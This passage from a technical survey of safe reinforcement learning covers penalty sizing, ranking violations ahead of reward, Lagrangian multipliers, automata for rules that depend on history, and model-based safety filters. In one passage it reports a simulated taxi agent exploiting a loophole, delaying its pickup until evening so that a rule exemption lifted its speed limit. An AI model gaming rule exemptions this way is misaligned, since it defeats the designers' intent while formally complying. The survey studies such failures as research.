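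*CSPO* (2026) describes the same effect in deep reinforcement learning, where large penalty coefficients amplify the variance of the updates and can make the agent too cautious. It also notes that a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost is nearly zero just above the limit, so exact agreement with the constrained problem typically requires an infinite coefficient. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C caused substantially fewer violations but made the agent learn the task more slowly. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, even though larger ones are equally good in theory.

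Kolobov and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise, and which costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of the state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which is more than the cost of the dead end itself. With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01. An agent that can choose between this state and a certain dead end will choose the dead end, although the state still offers a chance of success.

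Raising D solves the problem if the cost of the action is fixed. They say that raising D does not help, but this is only because the action's cost in their example rises with D. If the action always costs 1.01 and D rises to 1,000, the state costs 991.01 and the agent prefers it. For any fixed cost c, the problem disappears once D exceeds c/ε, which is a ratio of reward to probability like the one in the ledge example.

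Their remedy is to let the agent give up in any state for a penalty of D, so that no state has a higher cost than a dead end. This suits their example of a traveller who may miss a concert, where giving up costs the price of the ticket. It is less suitable when the dead end is a fatal accident, because the state with a remaining chance then has the same cost as the accident, so the agent has no reason to prefer that state.

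### Ranking violations before reward

Every threshold so far requires the possible gain from a violation to be bounded. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, rejects penalties because an agent whose rewards have no upper limit may always find one large enough to justify breaking a rule. Most engineered rewards are bounded, but a designer may not know the bound.

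Alcaraz's agent learns separate value functions for violations (Q_V) and reward (Q_R), with each violation counted as −1. In each state it keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V and, of those, picks the one with the highest Q_R. In one example, an autonomous taxi in a city detects a customer near a car park. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and stopping on the road is forbidden.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
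|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Any penalty above 40 per violation would lead to the same choice. If stopping were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 940, but the ranking would not need to change. The ranking also avoids the problem of delay. Alcaraz advises against discounting violations in tasks that end, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full.

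The drawback is that no reward, however large, can justify any additional risk. The agent would take the road rather than the ledge even if the chance of slipping were one in a billion and the reward for taking the ledge were a million. A small learning error, such as an estimate of −0.001 instead of 0, is also enough to eliminate a harmless action.

Alcaraz therefore proposes keeping every action whose Q_V is within a tolerance δ of the best. With δ = 0.05, the agent would refuse the ledge at a slip probability of 0.1 and accept it at 0.001. The tolerance is easier to interpret than a penalty because δ is an expected number of violations. But the agent applies it separately at every decision, so small risks can add up over a run.

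In a simulated taxi grid, the strict version learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version of the grid, the agent exploited a loophole by waiting until evening to collect its passenger, because a taxi running late with a passenger was then exempt from the speed limit. Ranking violations first gives absolute priority to avoiding them, but it doesn't prevent behaviour that the rules exempt.

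### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Constrained learning uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which removes the need to choose the penalty in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. Each round of training adds η · (J_c − d) to λ, where J_c is the policy's expected cost, d is the limit and η is a step size. If the result is negative, λ is set to zero.

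In the original ledge example with d = 0.05, the best policy takes the ledge while λ is below 10, so J_c is 0.1 and λ rises by 0.05η per round. Once λ passes 10, the best policy takes the road, so J_c is 0 and λ falls by the same amount. The updates bring λ to the right penalty without anyone calculating it, but λ then keeps oscillating around 10 as the agent switches between the two routes. On average over training, the agent falls on 5% of trips and earns 8.5, the same as with the coin toss. However, the final policy depends on when training stops, and it may be the one that always takes the ledge.

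If the limit is zero, λ never falls, because costs are never negative. It rises until the agent stops taking the risk, but small risks raise it slowly. With η = 1, λ takes about 100 rounds to reach 10 when the slip probability is 0.1, and about two million rounds to reach 1,990 when the probability is 0.001.

Researchers have mostly tried to reduce the swings. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated the multiplier as a controller and added terms that respond to the current excess cost and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulated tasks.

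A single λ also weights the penalty equally in every state. Some methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network may wrongly extend high multipliers from hazards to safe states nearby. Its remedy is to add a term that responds to a violation before the multiplier has adjusted.

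*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that neither fixed penalties nor learned multipliers guarantee a policy without violations. It proves a weaker result. If the penalty is large enough and at least one feasible policy exists, there is always a control input close to the optimal policy's choice that satisfies the constraints and makes progress on the task. A separate planner then has to find that input.

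The designer must also express the limit as an expected cost, although the aim is often to limit the probability of any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to δ. Without discounting, this also limits the probability of at least one unsafe step to δ. The limit can be much too strict when violations last for several steps. If every unsafe run contains ten unsafe steps, setting δ to 0.05 allows only one run in 200 to be unsafe, when the designer meant to allow one in 20.

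## Risk under rules that depend on history

Suppose a delivery robot may visit a workshop and a clean room, but must not enter the clean room after the workshop, because it would carry dust in. So far, a violation has meant entering a marked set of environment states, but no set of places can express this rule, because whether entering the clean room is a violation depends on where the robot has already been. The usual remedy is to add a record of the relevant history to the state.

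### Turning a rule into an automaton

A finite automaton can keep this record. It has a fixed number of states (the robot's rule needs three) and moves between them according to the label of each environment state the robot enters, such as "workshop" or "clean room".

| Automaton state | Meaning | After "workshop" | After "clean room" | After any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | workshop not yet visited | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
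| q₁ | workshop visited | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | rule broken | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

No transition leaves q₂, because nothing the robot does later can undo the violation.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such automata for regular safety properties. A rule is a safety property if a finite stretch of history is enough to prove any violation of it, and it is regular if a finite automaton can recognise those stretches. One example is "Never enter the clean room after the workshop". "Visit the charger at some point" is not a safety property, because the robot could always still go there later.

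Deadlines make automata larger because the states have to record how many steps have passed. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, one of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton needs about one state for each of those steps.

### Why the risk belongs to pairs of states

A product state (s, q) pairs the environment state s with the automaton state q. The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows:

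P( (s′, q′) | (s, q), a ) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L(s′) is the label of s′ and δ is the automaton's transition table.

Suppose half of the robot's trips start in the workshop and half in an office. Every trip then reaches a corridor C, where the robot chooses between two routes to the exit. A narrow passage P gives a total reward of 10, but with probability 0.2 an obstruction forces the robot through the clean room A. A longer route gives a total reward of 7 and never enters the clean room.

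| Product state | Minimal risk | Risk if the robot always takes the passage |
|---|---|---|
| (C, q₀) | 0 | 0 |
| (C, q₁) | 0 | 0.2 |
| (P, q₀) | 0 | 0 |
| (P, q₁) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (A, q₀) | 0 | 0 |
| (A, q₂) | 1 | 1 |

The passage has a risk of 0 or 0.2, depending on where the robot has been. If the robot always takes the passage, an estimate stored for P alone would average the two risks to 0.1. If only one trip in a hundred started in the workshop, the average would be 0.002, which looks negligible even though the risk for a robot from the workshop is still 0.2.

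A robot that observes only its location also has to make the same choice on every trip. Always taking the passage earns 10 but breaks the rule on 10% of trips, while always taking the long way earns 7 and never breaks it. A robot that observes the product state can take the passage from the office and the long way from the workshop, which earns 8.5 on average with no violations.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of breaking the rule equals the probability of reaching a product state whose automaton state is a violation. Because the automaton is deterministic, each path through the environment corresponds to exactly one path through the product, with the same probability. Backward search and value iteration therefore work unchanged on product states. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, add that a policy can be optimal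 even if it depends only on the current product state, so the agent needs no other memory.

The main drawback is the size of the product state space. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments is a grid of 225 cells with a rule whose automaton has 22 states, which gives 4,950 product states.

Identifying a doomed state requires both parts of the pair. For example, a submarine that needs ten steps to surface is doomed if five steps remain before the deadline, but it can still surface in time if twenty remain.

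A program can avoid building the whole product in advance by running the automaton alongside the agent and updating it after each step, as in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024). The paper also gives examples of rules under which earlier events make a danger acceptable. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, lava is forbidden until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge.

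The labels may be wrong because an agent may recognise an object only with some certainty, so Omi and colleagues give each label a probability. If the delivery robot's sensors miss the workshop on one visit in ten, the automaton stays in q₀ on those trips and the passage appears to have no risk.

Omi and colleagues penalise the agent whenever the automaton enters a part of its graph from which the rule can no longer be satisfied. They call this reward shaping, but the penalty is not cancelled later, and the agent gets no warning before the violation.

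### A potential based on the automaton state alone

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to give the agent an earlier signal. They first translate each step into a symbol for the automaton and give the agent's neural network the resulting automaton state as an extra input. This is the state augmentation. They then add a potential to the cost:

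new cost = cost(q′) + β( γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) ),

where β sets the weight of the added term. The potential is

Φ(q) = (1/2)^( T(q) / T₀ ),

where T(q) is the expected number of steps from automaton state q to a violation under the current policy, and T₀ is a baseline. They set T₀ to the length of an episode divided by the permitted cost. For a Safety Gym episode of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, this gives 40 steps. Φ is then 0.84 if a violation is 10 steps away on average, 0.5 at 40 steps and 0.03 at 200. The program estimates T(q) from the agent's own runs and updates it only between episodes, so the potential stays fixed within each run.

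This potential measures how soon a violation is likely to happen, which can differ greatly from how likely it is. In the ledge example, runs that end in a fall take an average of three steps to do so from L and two from D. Averaging only over those runs, with a baseline of 40, gives potentials of 0.95 and 0.97, although the risks are 0.1 and 1. If runs without a fall are instead counted as taking infinitely long, the potential of L is 0. The problem is smaller in Safety Gym, where an episode continues after a violation and often contains several.

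A more basic limitation is that Φ depends only on the automaton state. The delivery robot is in q₁ from when it leaves the workshop until it reaches the exit or breaks the rule, so the potential is the same in the corridor, in the passage and at the exit. Entering the passage is the mistake, but it barely changes the cost. A potential based on the minimal risk of product states would penalise the risk of 0.2 at that step.

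*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposite simplification and uses only the environment state. It combines safety, target and comfort requirements for tasks such as driving a model race car. A comfort requirement adds to the potential only to the extent that the car also meets the safety and target requirements. Each safety requirement is a condition on the current state, such as a positive distance to the walls, so no automaton is needed, but a rule about past events can be written this way only if the state already records them. Berducci and colleagues state that their potential preserves the optimal policy. This requires the potential to also be zero wherever a run ends, a condition their formula does not include.

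### What the automaton added in Safety Gym

Quint and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in 12 Safety Gym environments, with and without the automaton state as an extra input. The robot, a simple "Point" or a wheeled "Car", had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The table shows selected results from the last 25 training episodes, as fractions of those from unconstrained PPO. Environments whose names end in 2 are harder versions.

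| Environment | Violations, with automaton state | Violations, without | Return, with automaton state | Return, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Push1 | 0.042 | 0.496 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| Car-Push1 | 0.032 | 0.387 | 0.737 | 0.882 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.173 | 0.295 | 0.938 | 0.670 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.256 | 0.025 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.195 | 0.021 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.147 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

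Violations fell in nine of the 12 environments and rose in three. In Car-Button2 they rose from 0.009 to 0.147, but neither agent achieved more than about 3% of the unconstrained return, so the lower figure comes from an agent that made almost no progress on the task.

Total cost over training fell in 11 environments. Quint and colleagues count six in which the automaton state improved both that total cost and return. The count is four if violations at the end of training are used instead of total cost. The results are averages without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

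These experiments provide little evidence about rules that depend on history. The Safety Gym rule was not to touch a hazard, and the automaton's input was the reading for the nearest hazard, rounded to one of ten levels. The extra input gave the network a compact summary of distance, which the robot could already sense. This helped the network learn, but the agent did not need the input as a record of past events.

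Quint and colleagues found that state augmentation improved the trade-off between cost and return at every penalty weight λ they tried. Adding the potential helped less, increasing the return at a given cost only when λ was small, where both return and cost were high. One possible reason is that strongly penalised agents rarely violate the rule, so the expected time to a violation is far above the baseline and the potential is close to zero everywhere.

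Quint and colleagues' other experiments do use rules that depend on history. In several Atari games, one rule forbade moving left, right, left, right in sequence, and another forbade moving four times in the same direction. They searched for the settings with the fewest violations in each of eight combinations of game and rule, and the best settings included the potential in only three. In one of the other five, the rule against repeated moves in Breakout, a fixed penalty and the automaton state reduced violations to 0.45 per 100 steps, from 13.6 for an agent that received no penalty.

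The automaton state alone indicates risk much better for rules like these, because they concern the agent's own actions. After moving left, right, left, the agent is one move from a violation wherever it is, but it can always choose a different move. The minimal risk is therefore zero until the rule is broken, and until then only the policy risk distinguishes automaton states.

Quint and colleagues applied a similar rule to the joints of a simulated running robot, this time with the potential included. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 1,000, violations fell steadily from 81 to 17 per episode. The reward rose from 1,459 to 2,524 at a weight of 10, apparently because a moderate penalty on jerky movement helped the robot run, and then fell to 639 at a weight of 1,000.

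### Penalties that continue after the violation

An automaton also records violations, so a designer can keep penalising the agent afterwards. Adalat and Belardinelli build reward monitors, which calculate a reward at each step from a formal description of the task. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run. In their example, a self-driving car that runs a red light should not be able to get back to a positive return by driving well later.

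With a fixed negative reward at every step from the violation onward, the total penalty depends on when the violation happens. At −1 per step in a 100-step run, a car that runs a red light at step 11 loses 90, and one that does so at step 96 loses 5. The deterrent is therefore weakest near the end of a run, when the agent also has little future reward to lose.

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this when they train a policy to be as safe as possible. The agent receives a cost of 1 at every step after a violation, and discounting starts only at the violation. Every run with a violation has the same total cost, 1/(1 − γ), however late the violation happens. With γ = 0.99, this total is 100, so an expected cost of 20 in the passage after the workshop means a risk of 0.2.

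Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, needed a continuing penalty for a different reason. A temporal behaviour tree describes a task as a tree of smaller requirements, combined in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. Each run gets a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the task and negative if it does not, and whose size shows by how much. The agent's main reward is the change in the robustness of the history so far.

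For a safety rule, robustness depends only on the worst moment of the run, as does the margin that Ganai and colleagues criticised. If the robot goes 2 metres into a hazard zone, the run's robustness is −2 and cannot rise again. Without discounting, the robot then gets a reward of 0 whether it moves back towards the edge or stays where it is. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty that is proportional to the robot's current depth in the zone and accumulates until the robot leaves.

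Unlike a potential that preserves the optimal policy, their robustness term keeps its value at the end of the run. Apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, the agent maximises the expected value of U, its final robustness minus the accumulated safety penalties. U is never positive in a run that fails the task. If U* is its largest possible value, then

P(task satisfied) ≥ E[U] / U*.

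In a deterministic environment where the agent can achieve a positive U from almost every starting state, every optimal policy satisfies the task with certainty. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that in a random environment, the policy with the highest expected U may not be the one most likely to satisfy the task.

For example, suppose one policy satisfies the task with a margin of 10 in 90% of runs and narrowly fails in the rest, with U close to 0. Another always satisfies it with a margin of 1. The expected values are about 9 and 1, so the agent prefers the policy that fails in 10% of runs. With U* = 10, the bound guarantees a success rate of 90% for the first policy but only 10% for the second, which never fails. The safety penalty would have to exceed 80 in each failed run to reverse the preference.

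### When a potential on the automaton disrupts learning

Goodall and Belardinelli used the 225-cell grid and the 22-state automaton to compare two ways of assigning a value v(q) to each automaton state q. Both methods add γv(q′) − v(q) to the cost, so both have the form of potential-based shaping.

The first, automated shaping, runs value iteration on the automaton with a lower discount factor than the task's, so states closer to a violation get higher values. The second, cycle-based shaping, uses the length of the shortest path from q back to the automaton's initial state, which encourages the agent to return there quickly. States in which the rule is already broken have an infinite value.

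They tested automated shaping and cycle-based shaping on two learners. The first was their own method, which trains a separate safe policy. Automated shaping made its learning slightly unstable and its final result worse, while cycle-based shaping made learning more stable and let it reach the optimum. The second was Q-learning with a fixed penalty. Automated shaping made it collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while cycle-based shaping improved both safety and reward.

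Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to penalties being difficult to tune, since small changes in the cost or the penalty can upset the balance between safety and reward. In theory, a correct potential should not change that balance, but it can affect learning through the starting values, as Müller and Kudenko found. Automated shaping gives the initial automaton state a positive value, so each step the automaton stays there lowers the cost by (1 − γ)v(q₀). With a penalty weight of 10, γ = 0.99 and a value of 0.5, the agent would receive 0.05 for each of these steps, compared with 1 for reaching a coloured cell. Cycle-based shaping gives the initial state a value of 0, so this bonus does not arise.

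Cycle-based shaping may also have worked partly because its infinite value penalised violations more heavily. The proof that a potential preserves the optimal policy requires bounded values, and an infinite one acts like an enormous late penalty that is never offset.

The method would not suit every rule. The submarine's automaton returns to its initial state each time the submarine surfaces, but the delivery robot's automaton has no path from q₁ back to q₀, because the robot cannot undo its visit to the workshop. The value of q₁ would therefore be infinite, and the method would treat a permitted visit as a violation.

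The automaton does not affect how the environment changes, so the program can use each environment step to update the estimates for every automaton state. For example, if the delivery robot comes from the office and the obstruction forces it through the clean room, it breaks no rule, but the program can use the same step to learn what would have happened after a visit to the workshop. Without these "counterfactual experiences", both learners converged slowly, and Goodall and Belardinelli's method had a low probability of staying safe.

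## Looking ahead with a learned model

The calculations so far mostly relied on known transition probabilities, or at least on a list of possible transitions. An agent that has neither can learn a model of its environment from experience and use it to simulate what may happen next. A simulated violation does no harm, so the agent can learn from it before causing a real one.

The learner can use such predictions to penalise simulated runs that end in a violation, so that the policy learns to avoid them. Alternatively, a filter can check each action before the agent takes it and replace any that the model predicts to be too dangerous.

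### The theory behind Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), by Thomas and colleagues, sets the per-step penalty C above the bound derived earlier. That bound depends on H*, the longest possible delay between entering a doomed state and violating the constraint. For a car, H* is at most the number of steps it needs to brake to a halt.

Because a learned model makes errors, the theory replaces the single predicted next state with a set of possible ones, T̂(s, a). The model is "calibrated" if this set contains the true next state for every state and action. The agent then computes a pessimistic value by repeating the update

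Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of ( max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ).

In effect, an opponent picks the worst next state in the set and the agent responds with its best action, much as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The update converges to a single solution because discounting shrinks the difference between any two value estimates. If the model is calibrated, the set always contains the true next state, so the pessimistic value never exceeds the true one.

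By the main theorem, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe if at least one action in the current state has a pessimistic value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more. This threshold is the least an agent can earn by staying safe forever. The theorem holds because C is large enough to push the true value of every unsafe action below the threshold, and an unsafe action's pessimistic value is no higher than its true value.

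Suppose a robot stands near an edge and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold is 0. If the model correctly predicts that the robot can stand still, standing still has a pessimistic value of at least 0 and the theorem applies. On an unfamiliar, icy floor, the predicted set for standing still may include sliding over the edge. Every action may then have a negative value, in which case the theorem would not apply. Thomas and colleagues expect the condition to fail far from the states the agent has observed, but think it plausible that it holds for states in the agent's stored experience.

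The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics. In a random environment, a calibrated set would have to contain every possible next state. On the ledge, the opponent would always choose the slip and then the fall, so the agent would treat a fall from the ledge as certain, however rare the slip was. The paper's appendix on random dynamics yields no workable penalty and does not extend the pessimistic update. The paper has no experiments with random dynamics.

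### What the practical version changes

The tested algorithm uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict a normal distribution over the next state. The networks train on the same data from different random starting points, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent completes an episode with its current policy and stores every step.
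2. The program retrains the ensemble and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far.
3. It picks stored states and simulates ten steps from each with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
4. It updates the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated steps. If a step ends in a violation, the value of the next state is set to −C / (1 − γ).

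This version averages over the networks, whereas the theorem requires the worst case. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because using the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration.

Averaging the networks' predictions can give a very different value from taking the worst one. Suppose four of five networks predict that an action leads to a state worth 50, and the fifth predicts a violation worth −10.6, the single penalty calculated earlier for H* = 10 and γ = 0.99. The average is about 38, while the worst case is −10.6. An agent that uses the average would therefore choose this action over a safe alternative worth 30, even though one network predicts a violation. Averaging treats disagreement between the networks as a probability, but the formula for C assumes that the violation is certain.

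The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm used in the experiments. Using the worst of the networks' average predictions would not fully restore the guarantee either, because a few predicted points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state.

### The experiments

The four tasks use standard simulated robots that earn reward for moving forwards. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid violate the constraint by falling over, and Cheetah by touching the ground with its head. A violation ends the episode. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have rewarded safety indirectly.

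They compared SMBPO with two versions of MBPO, the model-based method it builds on. One had no penalty and the other had the upright bonus restored. The other baselines learn without a model of the environment:

- Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy when a safety critic predicts danger.
- Lagrangian relaxation adjusts a penalty on the risk.
- SQRL combines such a penalty with a filter on actions.
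- RCPO subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward.

Averaged over five runs, SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the model-free methods with far fewer violations. The paper plots the violations but gives no totals. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but violated the constraint more often, which suggests that the penalty itself helped. The tuned safety critics discounted later violations so heavily that the comparison is partly between a long and a short lookahead.

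Two later papers tested SMBPO again. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) found that SMBPO, MBPO and its own model-based method all had fewer violations during training than the model-free methods. It attributes this to the model-based methods needing less real experience, so some of SMBPO's advantage may come simply from learning faster. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), RPT, which gets an early warning of violations without a learned model, performed about as well as SMBPO overall and better on Hopper and Humanoid, with three runs per method.

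### How far ahead to look

A short simulation can miss a danger that develops slowly. Ten steps of 0.1 seconds cover one second, and over that horizon the faster of the two braking cars seemed safe although it was bound to hit the wall. SMBPO's value estimates extend this reach, because a penalty at the end of one simulation lowers the values of earlier states, where other simulations may end. But some simulation must first reach the violation from a state that the agent has visited. If H* is more than ten steps, the violation may already have been unavoidable from that state.

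A long simulation has the opposite problem, because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.01 and the dynamics multiply the existing error by g. After h steps, the error can reach

0.01 × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(h−1)).

| Steps | g = 1 | g = 1.05 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
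| 20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 11.6 |

The growth factors are illustrative, but the one-step error is realistic. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) measured errors below 0.01 in a pole-balancing task wherever their model counted as reliable. A violation in that task means the pole tilts by more than 0.42 radians. If each step's error fell entirely on the angle and then grew by 10% per step, the prediction would still be useful after ten steps, but after 20 the total error would exceed the limit itself. Eisele and colleagues assume that a pole that can no longer be saved may take between 10 and 50 steps to fail. Real errors may partly cancel, so the table shows how large the total error can get rather than its typical size.

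### Risk within the agent's sight

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) limits the lookahead to what the agent can observe. The agent can tell which states within a fixed number of steps are unsafe, and it estimates transition probabilities by counting the transitions it has experienced. It then computes each action's maximal finite-horizon risk, which is the probability of a violation within H steps if the agent takes the most dangerous actions afterwards.

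The agent may not take an action whose risk reaches a critical level. When the agent first visits a state, it may take only the safest of the remaining actions, and more are permitted as it visits the state more often. Among the permitted actions, it picks the one with the highest Q(s, a) minus a multiple of the risk. The method mainly works by filtering out risky actions. It subtracts risk only when choosing an action, not from the reward, so the learned Q-values contain no penalty.

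The horizon starts at the full observation range and shrinks to one step as visits accumulate. This allows bolder exploration, but the agent looks ahead the fewest steps when its model is most accurate.

In a slippery grid where moves succeeded 85% of the time, the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. The share of episodes ending in an unsafe cell fell from 36.48% to 0%, and training took 170 episodes instead of 500. In a Pacman game with over 80,000 states, failures fell from 52.69% to 10.77%. Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the grid's critical level at 0.82, close to the 85% success rate. Such a high level is hard to avoid with maximal risk, which assumes the most dangerous next move. From a cell beside an unsafe one, that move succeeds with probability 0.85, so moving to such a cell has a risk of at least 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, however careful the agent would be afterwards.

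Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume the safest later actions and take the uncertainty of the estimate into account. If the estimated risk has mean m and variance V, their agent can be confident to level C that the risk is at most

m + √( V · C / (1 − C) ).

For a mean of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.01 and C = 0.9, this gives 0.04. The filter compares this figure with a risk limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the filter allows only those with the lowest mean risk. The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state.

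The table shows average failures on a similar bridge, where moves went wrong 4% of the time. The priors are the agent's initial beliefs about its moves.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 |
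| Q-learning with a penalty, no filter | – | 1,500 | 990.5 |

With a limit of 0.01, the accurate prior led to more failures than the weak one. Under the weak prior, the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction was 6.25% instead of 1%, so the agent stayed one cell further from danger. With no prior information and a strict limit, the estimated risk of every action near a hazard was above the limit, so the agent picked an action at random and, if nothing bad happened, repeated it on every later visit. In one run it mostly stayed in a single cell until it slipped off.

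Mitta and colleagues also varied the horizon in a smaller Pacman game. The agent failed in 77 of 311 episodes when it looked two steps ahead and in 68 of 275 when it looked three steps ahead, about 25% in both cases. The extra step brought no visible benefit, though this is weak evidence because there was only one agent per setting.

### Three lookahead methods from 2026

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a Bayesian planner, which keeps a probability distribution over possible models. Each simulation draws one model from this distribution and uses it to search a tree of possible actions. If a separate check finds that the planner's preferred action is too likely to break the specification on the next step, the agent takes the planner's second choice, which does not have to pass this check.

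On a 10-by-10 slippery grid, the check reduced violations over 40 training episodes by about 13%, from 21.51 to 18.67. Almost all of the difference arose between episodes 10 and 20. The model had probably learned too little before then, and afterwards violations accumulated at nearly the same rate with and without the check. The reported spreads overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An environment can also change after the agent has learned its model. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) considers driving where conditions such as traffic density change between episodes. One network summarises the current conditions, a second forecasts the next ones, and a third predicts a cautious lower limit for the car's clearance from other vehicles. A filter simulates many sequences of control inputs and keeps those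 whose predicted clearance stays large enough under every plausible forecast. If none qualifies, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

Suppose the range of forecasts misses the true conditions with probability at most α, and the real clearance falls below its predicted limit with probability at most q at each step. Adding up these failure probabilities gives

P( clearance stays sufficient for n steps ) ≥ 1 − α − nq.

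With α = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the guarantee is 85% for ten steps and 75% for 20. For 1,000 steps, the paper adds up the bounds for blocks of n steps. To keep the total below 5% with ten-step blocks, α + 10q must be below 0.0005. The theorem requires the filter to find an acceptable sequence, so it does not cover the fallback. Because the filter chooses among many candidates, it may favour those whose clearance the network overestimates, which would make the assumed q too low.

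In a simulated motorway merge with frequent changes, 17.52% of runs without a filter ended in a collision. A fixed constraint reduced this to 6.72%, and a constraint based on current conditions reduced it to 2.74%. Forecasting alone lowered it only slightly further, to 2.03%, but calibrating the forecasts' uncertainty brought it down to 0.21%. Tomashevskiy also reports fewer collisions on other road layouts, but the averages listed for the highway, 11.76% and 0.34%, exactly match those in the detailed results for the merge, which suggests a mix-up.

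Eisele and colleagues combine a penalty with a filter. They train the filter entirely in simulation. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and for which the model is reliable. If the run reaches a violation or leaves the region where the model is reliable, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ) and the run ends. The filter therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as violations. Simulations also stop, without a penalty, when too much uncertainty accumulates, so the lookahead can lengthen as the model improves. In the real environment, the filter changes dangerous actions to the nearest permitted ones, and the policy that learns the task receives a penalty based on the size of each correction.

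If a run fails after T steps, its return is (1 − 2γ^T) / (1 − γ). From the filter's value Q, one can therefore calculate

E[γ^T] = ( 1 − (1 − γ)Q ) / 2,

which is the discounted risk that Massiani and colleagues defined, except that leaving the reliable region also counts as failure. The bound on the expected time to failure follows:

E[T] ≥ log_γ( ( 1 − (1 − γ)Q ) / 2 ).

With γ = 0.99, Q lies between −100 and 100. Q = 90 means a discounted risk of 0.05 and an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps. Q = 0 means an expected time to failure of at least 69 steps, but half of all runs could still fail immediately if the other half never failed. The discounted risk is more informative than the expected time, because dividing it by γ^n gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within n steps. For Q = 90 and n = 100, the bound is about 14%. All these figures assume that Q is exact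 and that the model is correct.

The methods differ in how they use their predictions:

| Method | Later actions | Lookahead | Use of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | current policy | 10 steps | penalty in the reward |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | most dangerous | observation range, shrinking to 1 step | filter, with risk also subtracted when choosing |
| Mitta and colleagues | safest | 2 or 3 steps | filter |
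| Hau and Abate | none | 1 step for the safety check | filter |
| Tomashevskiy | candidate sequence | at least 10 steps | filter |
| Eisele and colleagues | policy corrected by the filter | until the model is too uncertain | penalty to train a filter |

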